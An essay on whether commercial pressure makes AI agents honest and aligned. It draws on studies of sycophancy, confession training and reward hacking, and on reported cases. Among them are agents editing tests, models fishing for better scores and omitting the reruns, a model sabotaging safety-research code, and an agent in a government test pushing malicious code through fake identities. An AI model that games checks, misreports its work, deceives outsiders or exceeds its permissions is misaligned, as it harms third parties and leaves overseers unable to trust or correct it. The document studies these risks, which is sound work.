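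Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read an AI response to somebody else's conflict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic model or one that might disagree.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were also 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* that covers three experiments with 2,405 people, and again found that a single conversation could worsen people's judgement in this way.

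Training a model on these ratings would reward flattery. But the experiments measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and some might change their minds if the quarrel got worse. Users also ask for personal advice partly to feel better, which matters less to a company asking an agent whether its accounts balance.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering model to a huge number of users when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

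OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked useful. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

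Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it partly for that reason. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

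Optimists can fairly point out that OpenAI reversed the bad update within days and promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. But the trial was itself a small market test in which users tried two versions, and the flattering one did better, even though the experts who disagreed were right. The flattery was also crude enough for people to recognize and mock, and OpenAI had 500 million weekly users who could notice it. A slightly flattering model would probably have passed the trial and stayed in use.

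In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. The version they wanted back was milder than the one from April, so the protest isn't evidence that they wanted flattery that extreme. But they did put commercial pressure on OpenAI for reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

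### Grading the work

Optimists can reply that companies buying work have more at stake than people rating a chat. An engineer with a broken database, for example, has a stronger reason to complain than someone who received bad advice about a quarrel. This is a good reply, but having a stake in the answer isn't always enough to catch errors. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues were paid for correct verdicts and could run the code, but still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. A company that uses a program for months, though, has much more time to find the faults than the students did.

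Developers can also reward agents for passing automatic tests. Flattery can't affect the results, but agents can still cheat. During the development of *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, some agents edited the test files and others found the solution in the project's history. Each shortcut appeared in up to about a fifth of cases before the developers blocked it. Hardening the tests removes these shortcuts, but developers have to discover each one first.

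Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out how generous a checked reward must be to keep a model honest. Their model inspects a program that may contain a bug. It can say that the program is correct, which tests can't prove, or it can say that there is a bug and give an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. Let *b* be the reward for saying "correct", *r* the reward for a confirmed bug, and *p* the chance that the model's input really exposes the bug. On a faulty program, the lazy answer always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Honesty should therefore survive when

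$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on small models with logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. One of their code models had a *p* of 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be about 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked claim that all was well. Runs well below the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, but no run above it did. But a higher reward for finding bugs isn't always better. At a ratio of 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, because they had learned to report bugs that weren't there.

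Practice can also restore honesty. In one set of puzzle runs just below the threshold, four models trained with a real checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. Four others received random rewards with the same initial average, and all of them ended up bluffing. The real checker rewarded models for getting better at proving their honest answers, which made honesty more profitable. Optimists could expect something similar from customers who pay extra for work they can verify. But a customer who pays full price for an unverified "all done" raises *b*, so the agent then needs a larger reward for telling the truth.

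Developers could also base rewards on delayed outcomes. They can wait a month to see whether the converted database still works, but they can't easily wait ten years to see whether an investment was sound. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight instead, which helps only as far as the simulation is accurate. Developers can learn from failures in use as well. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and built new tests from the failures. Improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Optimists predict this kind of response, and it works for failures that somebody has noticed.

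### Rewarding honest reports separately

Even when a test measures the work perfectly, an agent gets no credit for admitting that the work failed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained groups of agents on shared rewards. In two of three test scenarios, the agents became less likely to report problems to humans, although they usually still recognized the problems. They may have reported less often because training never rewarded them for telling an outsider.

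OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model separately for honesty. The model first answers the user and then writes a report called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

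OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. Most of the missed violations seemed to come from confusion about the instructions or from errors that the model hadn't noticed.

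A more revealing experiment used a judge that counted words badly. The model had to write sentences with a given number of words, and it learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a comparison in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, training rewards the trick. In the confession, the model can deny the trick, which may again work 50% of the time, or admit it and show what it did. The judge can easily confirm an admission, so admitting the trick should earn the reward more than 50% of the time. This is the strongest support in these experiments for the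 premise that being honest is the easiest way to seem honest, but the premise holds only if the model knows what it did wrong and the judge accepts true admissions more often than it misses false denials.

In a follow-up with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that models that misbehaved became more likely to say plainly that they had broken an instruction. The results were worse on a test in which a high score would stop the developers from releasing the model. After training, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid the high score. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer honestly about everything on the list but not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

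In *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critic on the forum LessWrong accepts that honesty is probably easier for current models but doubts that this will last. A judge may find a model's claim that nothing went wrong as hard to check as the original work. A model that can predict which denials will pass has less reason to confess. OpenAI's training was also small, so its results provide little evidence about whether a longer run would teach the model to make such predictions.

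Related methods have had some success. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes it had just made. When later given a secret objective to pursue during a task, the model tended to reveal it when questioned, even under instructions to conceal it. Training the same model to work and to confess could make it worse at the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an add-on that stays off while the model does its normal job.

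These methods can give a developer a more truthful account of what an agent did, but they work partly because they protect the model from the consequences of confessing, which customers don't do. If the engineer cancels the contract after reading about two bad tables, the developer may use confessions only for its own monitoring and leave them out of the morning report.

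## Whether selection for honest reports reaches an agent's aims

The argument's last premise is that an agent honest enough to sell is also aligned. Suppose competition works as the optimists hope, and the engineer who delegated the database move now gets a true report every morning. An aim here means a result that the agent keeps steering towards when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything about that result. Customers see only part of an agent's conduct and never its aims, so defending the premise requires some reason to think that pressure on visible conduct changes those aims.

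### What a falling incident count can mean

The best-known objection is a story by Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), he imagines companies selling customer service agents that give false information, insult people or refuse reasonable questions. The companies provoke these failures in tests, penalize the bad answers and reinforce better ones. Complaints fall, and some observers conclude that "the market takes care of it", because nobody can sell an unsafe product.

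Later in the story, agents do research and trade in markets. Some agents fake data to make a new algorithm look good, and people use it for a while before noticing that it doesn't help. Others make money by breaking into bank accounts. The companies respond as they did before, and incidents become rare. At one company, a manager points to a chart showing fewer incidents with more powerful models, and extends the line towards zero. A colleague answers that smarter agents may have become better at not getting caught.

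The chart records only detected cheating, so it can't show whether that argument is right. As with other hidden failures, training can lower the recorded amount in two ways.

| | Jobs with cheating (*q*) | Share of cheating caught (*d*) | Incidents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| The agent cheats less | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| The agent hides it better | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

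Customers would renew their contracts in either case, and might even prefer the agent that hides its cheating if cheating lets it finish more jobs. An inspection not used in training could distinguish the two agents. If it caught 80% of all cheating, it would find cheating in 0.8% of the first agent's jobs and 8% of the second's. But if a developer then trains the agent on those findings, the inspection can no longer serve this purpose, and the developer has to invent another.

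Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked especially clean during a crackdown on doping because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use. His second comparison, to King Lear, covers an agent that isn't hiding anything yet. Lear had to use his daughters' behavior while he held power to predict how they would treat him once they held it. Every sale takes place while customers can still cancel the contract, so even a perfect sales record is little evidence of how an agent would behave if nobody could switch it off.

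Karnofsky wrote the story to make a danger easy to picture and made most of his arguments in other essays. The story shows that a clean record fits both explanations, but not that the bad one is likely.

### Long-term aims that nobody asked for

An agent that hides a failed test is a nuisance, but Karnofsky's story includes a more frightening one, which behaves well for years because it is waiting for a better opportunity. It isn't obvious why training would produce such an agent.

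Computer scientists Boaz Barak, who later worked on OpenAI's confessions, and Ben Edelman had already argued that selection for honest reports mostly wouldn't reach an agent's aims. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) distinguishes short-term goals, such as writing a program that meets a specification, from long-term ones, such as choosing a company's strategy for the next decade. They expected most of AI's usefulness to come from systems with short-term goals, since people can judge that kind of work on its own merits. They also argued that the distant future of real companies and countries is so unpredictable that extra intelligence soon stops helping.

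Barak and Edelman think an agent trained on separate tasks won't sacrifice reward on one task for the sake of the next, because training never rewarded such a sacrifice. Their example is an agent that writes software and earns a reward whenever a program passes its tests. Once deployed, the agent also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test today, lose a little reward, and then pass easily for months, but they don't expect it to. They point out that GPT-3, an early language model, learned to predict one word at a time and didn't write "blah" endlessly. It might have done so if it had been maximizing its score over a whole page, because the next "blah" is very easy to predict after ten or so repetitions.

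The essay concedes in a footnote that training on short tasks could produce long-term aims by accident. In a reply under the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how this could happen. Edelman, posting as benedelman, connected the scenario with Christiano's earlier post *Another (outer) alignment failure story*.

Christiano's example is a company that rewards a coding agent for how well its software does in the first hour after release, because running a program reveals more than reading it. The agent discovers that it can also score well by tampering with the logs or suppressing users' complaints. Weeks later somebody notices, and the company adds the episode to the training data as an example of what not to do. The agent may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only not to tamper in ways that people will discover later. The second lesson requires thinking about events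 long after the first hour, so the company would have trained the agent to plan ahead when it wanted one with a short-term goal.

The same thing can happen without any training on the incident, if developers discard the agents they catch. Christiano imagined that 5% of agents are patient, with long-term goals, and the other 95% take any quick opportunity to tamper. Out of 100 such agents, a screen that catches 90% of the tampering ones leaves 9 or 10 of them and all 5 patient ones, so about a third of the survivors are patient. A screen that catches 99% leaves about 1 tampering agent and all 5 patient ones, so 84% of the survivors are patient.

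That calculation leaves out honest agents. If the original group also contained 200 of them, they would all pass, and only about 2% of the survivors of the stricter screen would be patient cheats. Screening removes careless cheats but doesn't separate honest agents from patient cheats. How many of each remain depends on how often training produces them, which is what the two sides really disagree about.

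Christiano thought that patient agents might be fairly common. An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do well in training, because doing well protects the goal from further changes. Edelman called this speculative but plausible, and raised two objections. The first was that training should favour agents that just want to do the task, because they can improve through practice over many tasks, whereas an agent with a different real goal has to work out on every task why it should do the task well. The second was that the pretence would have to be extremely consistent. Agents that sometimes slipped would alarm people, and companies would notice the effect on their profits.

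Neither of them was certain. Christiano's wild guess was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem, and he put the chance of serious trouble from agents protecting a goal at 25%. He also thought it more likely than not that AI systems won't take over the world. Part of the essay is dated, because in 2022 training by trial and reward had succeeded mainly in games, and developers now use it to train agents for jobs that take hours or days. Short-term rewards are less reassuring when the tasks that earn them take longer.

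### Customers who aren't frightened

In another forum discussion, one optimist made a looser version of the case, arguing that frightening AI systems tend to be bad products. People can't see why such systems act as they do and can't easily steer them, and a company won't deploy a system with even a 1% chance of severe failure. On this view, commercial pressure should favour systems that aren't frightening.

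A critic agreed that the pressure exists but thought it pushes developers to avoid making systems that do scare customers and regulators, rather than systems that *should* scare them. Another participant added that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to act harmless. The same person argued that openly misaligned systems could still earn money as long as their owners controlled the systems' goals, and that researchers would build some of them without any commercial motive.

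The optimist and the critic disagreed most sharply about reliability. The optimist thought that making products work dependably would solve much of the alignment problem. The critic thought it could make things worse, and compared AI agents to people plotting a coup. The critic argued that the government would be better off if the plotters all had dementia, and that you could tell whether they did from how competently they worked before the coup.

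The comparison assumes that there is a plot. If there isn't one, dependable agents are what everybody wanted. Still, it identifies one certain effect of market pressure. Buyers pay for agents that remember instructions, recover from mistakes and carry plans through. An agent with bad aims needs these abilities too, and the market supplies them whether or not it influences the agent's aims.

### Why alignment might come anyway

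The optimists' best reply is that people shouldn't believe in hidden aims without evidence of them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The colleague could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody would think so without a specific reason. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often with new tools and in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever find them plotting.

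The three run Mechanize, a startup that sells simulated workplaces for training agents, so they have a financial interest in the answer. They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers get only one try. Their reasoning is that developers can correct mistakes only until AI is able to overpower humanity, and that no test done before that point proves a method will work after it.

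Barnett and colleagues deny that a sharp line separates before and after. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and that AI systems should pass through a similar middle range. During that time people can observe problems and correct them, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without a great theoretical breakthrough. OpenAI released the models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions.

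This is a strong argument against the idea that everything depends on a single moment. A long middle period would give developers many chances to learn, and an agent that tried something too early would give itself away. But a long period helps only with failures that somebody can observe during it. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is also the kind of record that Karnofsky's imaginary manager points to. The cookie example is a better argument, but unlike an AI agent, the colleague in it has not been retrained for years after every poisoned batch that someone noticed.

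Barnett and colleagues also think that training shapes an AI's motives more directly than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. Evolution could shape human motives only through genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. The usual training method for AI adjusts every connection in the network directly, so Barnett and colleagues expect developers to get something close to what they train for. They may well be right, but a close match is less reassuring when developers train for approval, because a model that learns exactly what raters reward will also learn what raters fail to notice.

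Barnett had made a more modest version of the case about GPT-4 in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He accepts that the model's apparent ethics could be fake, but thinks it more plausible that its good behaviour carries over to new situations, like other things that models learn. He adds that this doesn't prove that systems smarter than people will be easy to align. Christiano, despite his worries, has made a similar suggestion by analogy with animal breeding. If people bred humans for friendliness, the results would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, but this might fail for creatures far more capable than any living person.

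The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, arguing that models have mostly become better at following developers' intentions under increasing training pressure. He relies especially on the reasoning that models write out before they act. He argues that models aren't yet good enough at hiding things to keep a plan out of that text, so people would have read about it there if models were scheming to take power. This answers part of Karnofsky's objection because it offers evidence beyond the models' behavior. The argument holds only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and Garriga-Alonso notes that training can teach a model to hide its scheming there.

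He also cites an experiment by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, who trained a model with rewards based on a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, although the researchers never updated the detector as the model changed. Garriga-Alonso was surprised that it could be so easy. But Cundy and Gleave also found that the same kind of training sometimes taught models to evade the detector, especially when it missed many lies.

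Everyday dishonesty is harder to fit into this argument. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as his essay, on impossible programming tasks. The instructions told the model not to write code that merely matched the test cases, and to report any task that couldn't be done. It still cheated 35% of the time. In the discussion of the essay, a user described asking ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document that it couldn't read, and said it made up convincing ones. Others thought this was an ordinary error, not a lie. Garriga-Alonso called it a reliability problem, but conceded that it shifted his view a little. Failures like these suggest that a developer's wish for honest agents had not yet produced them, even with customers demanding the same thing, though they don't suggest that the agents were plotting.

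### A model that learned to cheat and then did worse

Experiments can test more directly whether agents that are honest at work also tend to be aligned more broadly. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic let a model learn reward hacking to see what else it would learn.

Researchers started with a model trained to predict text and told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through extra training documents. One trick was to end the program early so that the grader recorded a pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks where they knew the tricks would work, and the model learned to cheat.

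The researchers then tested the model for other kinds of misbehaviour, which rose in every test at about the point in training where cheating became common. The model reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, including tools for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time, though nothing in its training had rewarded sabotage.

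This supports the sixth premise more than most critics would expect. If cheating on tests spreads into worse behaviour, a developer who removes the cheating because customers hate it may also remove much of the worse behaviour. Preventing the model from hacking did work as a remedy. Commercial pressure for honest work would then improve an agent's aims as a side effect.

But in some runs the researchers weakened this connection by telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Garriga-Alonso takes the result to mean that cheating usually leads to wider misbehaviour because the model comes to see itself as bad, and that permission removes its reason to see itself that way.

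So an agent can cheat constantly at work and behave fairly well elsewhere. The reverse, good behavior at work and bad behavior elsewhere, matters more for the argument about markets, and the study found something close to it. When the researchers gave the cheating model ordinary safety training, based on conversations, it behaved well in conversation-like tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A customer who tried it out by chatting would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training did much better, so the failure was avoidable, but a developer has to know that the variety is needed.

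How a developer removes cheating may therefore matter as much as whether it does. Customers would see fewer bad reports whether the developer closed the loophole or punished the cheating that inspectors found. Closing the loophole prevents the model from learning to cheat through it. With punishment alone, the model keeps practising the cheating that inspectors miss, while also being trained to treat cheating as wrong.

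The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary development, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks where they would work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* presents the result as proof that reward hacking in training can make models misaligned entirely naturally. It also holds that developers haven't yet encountered the conditions that would make such misalignment hard to fix. One condition it expects is that training by reward will inadvertently select for misaligned models.

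### An attack during a test

In July 2026, a model misbehaved towards real people while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, which isn't how companies offer these models to the public. On 28 July, security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a public software project.

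The agent had also created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, according to a statement by the institute that the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted. The maintainer refused. The institute knew of no real-world harm, but called what had happened a serious security incident.

The institute had run the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, including this one, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

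Researchers could learn more about a model's aims by repeating the scenario and telling the model that the target is a real person with no connection to the test. Suppose the model attacked just as often but said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. That result would cast doubt on Garriga-Alonso's expectation that models will behave once they know what people want from them, and equal doubt on whether people can judge an agent's aims by interviewing it.

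Better results from newer models could also be hard to interpret. If those models attacked less often but also stated more often that they were being tested, they might care more about not harming strangers, or they might behave better when they recognize a test.

An invented example shows how one might start to separate better behavior from recognition of tests. An older model attacks in 40 of 100 runs and never mentions being tested. A newer one attacks in 10 of 100 runs and mentions a test in 60. If all ten attacks came in the 40 runs where it didn't mention a test, its attack rate in those runs was 25%. It has improved, but by much less than a fall from 40% to 10% suggests. This comparison could still mislead, because a model may recognize a test without writing so, and some of the remaining runs may have been harder in other ways.

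The filters and the internet access limit what we can infer from the incident about ordinary products. It is still evidence against the view that misalignment exists only in stories, because nobody asked the agent to deceive the maintainer. For the argument about markets, the most important detail is that the agent deceived the maintainer rather than a customer. A customer who wanted the challenge solved might have received a true report that it was solved.

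### When the buyer gains and someone else pays

An agent can be honest with its buyer and still treat other people badly. An agent that negotiates contracts could invent a rival offer, get a lower price and then tell its user exactly what it did. The user has no complaint about the report and may not object to the lie either. The earlier forum exchange on obedience raised the same problem with an agent that defrauds a bank for its user.

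Suppose the agent negotiates 1,000 contracts a year, and the invented offers save its user $500 on each. If 1% of the lies are discovered and each discovery costs the user $20,000 in damages and lost business, the user gains $500,000 and loses $200,000, for a net gain of $300,000. The user loses money overall only if more than 2.5% of the lies are discovered. These figures stay the same when the agent reports honestly to the user. The suppliers would prefer a different agent, but they don't choose it.

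In the exchange with his critics, Edelman asked how much of the harm from misalignment would fall on the people who use AI. He granted that the pessimists' argument would be convincing if nearly all of it fell on outsiders. But he guessed that using a misaligned agent would be more like employing a dishonest accountant than like emitting carbon dioxide. Companies work hard to avoid shoddy accounting, even when doing so is expensive in the short run.

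Another participant thought that society would suffer most of the harm, and compared the situation to the overuse of antibiotics. Each business would do whatever made its immediate problem go away, while the harm built up elsewhere. On this view, companies might all adopt the same standard fix for misbehaving agents, and regulators might even require it, although the fix only taught agents to look better.

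Edelman's guess is reasonable for an agent that steals from its own user or ruins the user's products. But his accounting example depends heavily on auditors, courts and prison sentences. Companies fear shoddy accounting partly because the law makes them pay for harm to investors and lenders. Buyers have a similar reason to want a decent agent if outsiders can discover the harm and sue, but market selection gives them no such reason when outsiders can't, even if the agent's reports are honest.

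Alignment with the user doesn't fill this gap, since some users intend the harm. Garriga-Alonso discusses an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, in which a model acted as a trading agent. One person mentioned a secret merger and warned about insider trading, while another stressed that everybody was counting on the agent. The agent bought 2,000 shares and hid the reason. He reads this as obedience, in which the agent inferred that the humans wanted the illegal trade and wanted to be able to deny it. The agent almost never misbehaved when the instructions strongly discouraged such trades, and did so nearly every time when they encouraged them.

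If he is right, a bank that wants lawful trades can get them by asking clearly, which supports the optimists, but a bank that wants unlawful trades can get those too. The second bank's managers would also have a reason to avoid an agent that reports fully and truthfully, because the morning page would prove that they knew about the trades.

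## Trials and surveys on whether buyers can judge the work

Customers' ability to reward an honest agent depends on *d*, the chance that they notice a hidden failure and trace it to the agent. Researchers can't measure *d* by counting complaints, because customers don't complain about failures they haven't noticed. They can estimate *d* better by giving people a job with a known outcome and recording what they believe about it.

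### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a research organization that tests AI models, ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

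The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

Suppose a company pays one of these programmers $100 an hour for a job that would take ten hours without AI. With AI it takes 11.9 hours, but the programmer thinks it would have taken almost 15 without AI, so the company believes it saved about $300 when it lost $190.

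Those tools are now out of date, and METR's later attempt to repeat the measurement gave a less clear result. METR (2026) reported in February that programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks the tools of late 2025 probably did speed programmers up, but it can't tell by how much. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many programmers relied on AI so heavily that they refused to work without it, which ruined the comparison.

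That refusal is some evidence that the tools had become worth having, and optimists can treat it as a customer's judgment. But the programmers in the first trial also thought well of tools that were slowing them down. In METR's (2026) survey, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although the trial running that month found a slowdown. The two results aren't directly comparable, because value differs from speed and the survey and trial involved different people. Still, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind.

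The trial tested whether people notice that AI is slowing them down, which is easier to measure than whether they notice bad work. The experiments by Wen and colleagues give rough figures for bad work. After the models were trained for approval, evaluators still caught about 52% of the wrong programs and 30% of the wrong answers. If customers did as well, the market argument would still be strong. In the earlier numerical example, a markup of 0.19 kept a seller honest when users noticed every error, and the markup rises only to about 0.25 when they notice half (*d* = 50%).

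However, those evaluators were looking for mistakes, and a company delegates work partly so that it doesn't have to check the work. If it inspects one job in ten and catches half of the failures in those jobs, *d* is 5%. The markup in the example then rises to about 1.42, and a user with a lot at stake does better buying unchecked answers.

### Research delegated to agents

Open-ended research is harder to judge than a program because there is no test to run at the end. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that other scientists had just answered in unpublished papers, then asked those scientists to grade the agents' work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a prediction model no longer resemble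 its training data.

The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model and a separate budget for experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. On a scale from 1 to 6, the scientists gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

A buyer without the scientists' knowledge would have noticed some of the faults. Both papers exceeded the page limit, one had no charts in its main text, and the original versions were so hard to read that the researchers asked the agents to rewrite them. The more damaging faults were harder to see. In the detector project, the agent tried a few hand-designed measures on small or artificial data, saw them fail and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the scientists, called this "a huge leap". A company that had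 paid for the answer might well have dropped the project and never discovered any error.

The agents' honesty made up for part of this. They abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The reports that came with the first submissions also included the "Weak Reject" from the agents' own reviewer, so even a reader with no expertise would have known to be careful. But that grade was too generous, and the final reports also cited a much more favorable review from another AI tool.

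The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues include Kapoor and Narayanan, the two computer scientists who expect markets to favour well-controlled AI. The team also disclosed that some core members doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These limitations are unlikely to have turned good papers into clear rejections.

The agents in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) were less scrupulous. The research group Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training language models, then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. When the evaluators compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure was 15%. Fable 5 achieved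 no real improvement.

Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average and typically varies by 2 points from run to run. The best of ten runs will average about 53, so reporting only that run makes the method look useful. Their transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its own.

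Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but they left out the facts that made the results unimpressive. A customer with money but no expertise could have caught the inflated scores by paying for a few fresh runs, but recognizing an old idea takes knowledge of the field. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, later got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training, and didn't mention where the idea came from. A customer who didn't know that method would have thought the model had invented it.

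GPT-5.6 Sol behaved better when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with it. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. This may be because Epoch's task had a score to beat, and luck can raise a score. Honest reports on one kind of job didn't guarantee honest reports on another, so a customer's good experience with an agent may not carry over to new kinds of work.

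Customers who know a job well can judge it much better. Epoch tested AI on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) held the models to the standards Epoch expects of human work, and the best two scored 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met the standard for an Epoch employee. Epoch's staff noticed many shortcomings, but grading took them more work than most standard benchmarks do. A company that delegates a job because nobody on its staff can do it has nobody who can grade the work this way.

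Judging AI work may get harder over time, even for experts. Mollick (2026) observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps in the newest models are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR, which mainly tests models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

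### Rising use and falling trust

Many customers say they are on their guard. The best-known evidence comes from an annual survey of programmers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. ADTmag (2026) puts the 2025 sample at 49,009 people in 166 countries. The figures on trust below come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and those on distrust and favourable views come from Tech Brew (2025).

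| Programmers who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust its accuracy | 31% | 46% |
| View AI tools favourably | 70% | 60% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 51% of them used or planned to use tools whose accuracy they didn't trust.

AI use was still high in 2026. In an April survey by Stack Overflow, 40% of developers and 50% of senior executives said they used AI agents daily. Dubach, a blogger, collected three other surveys in which at least 90% of programmers used AI; one covered 121,000 people at over 450 companies. In March, Stack Overflow (2026) found that distrust of the results was still the biggest obstacle to learning with AI, cited by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. Only 1% used AI alone, and 58% combined it with technical documentation, which they could check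 it against.

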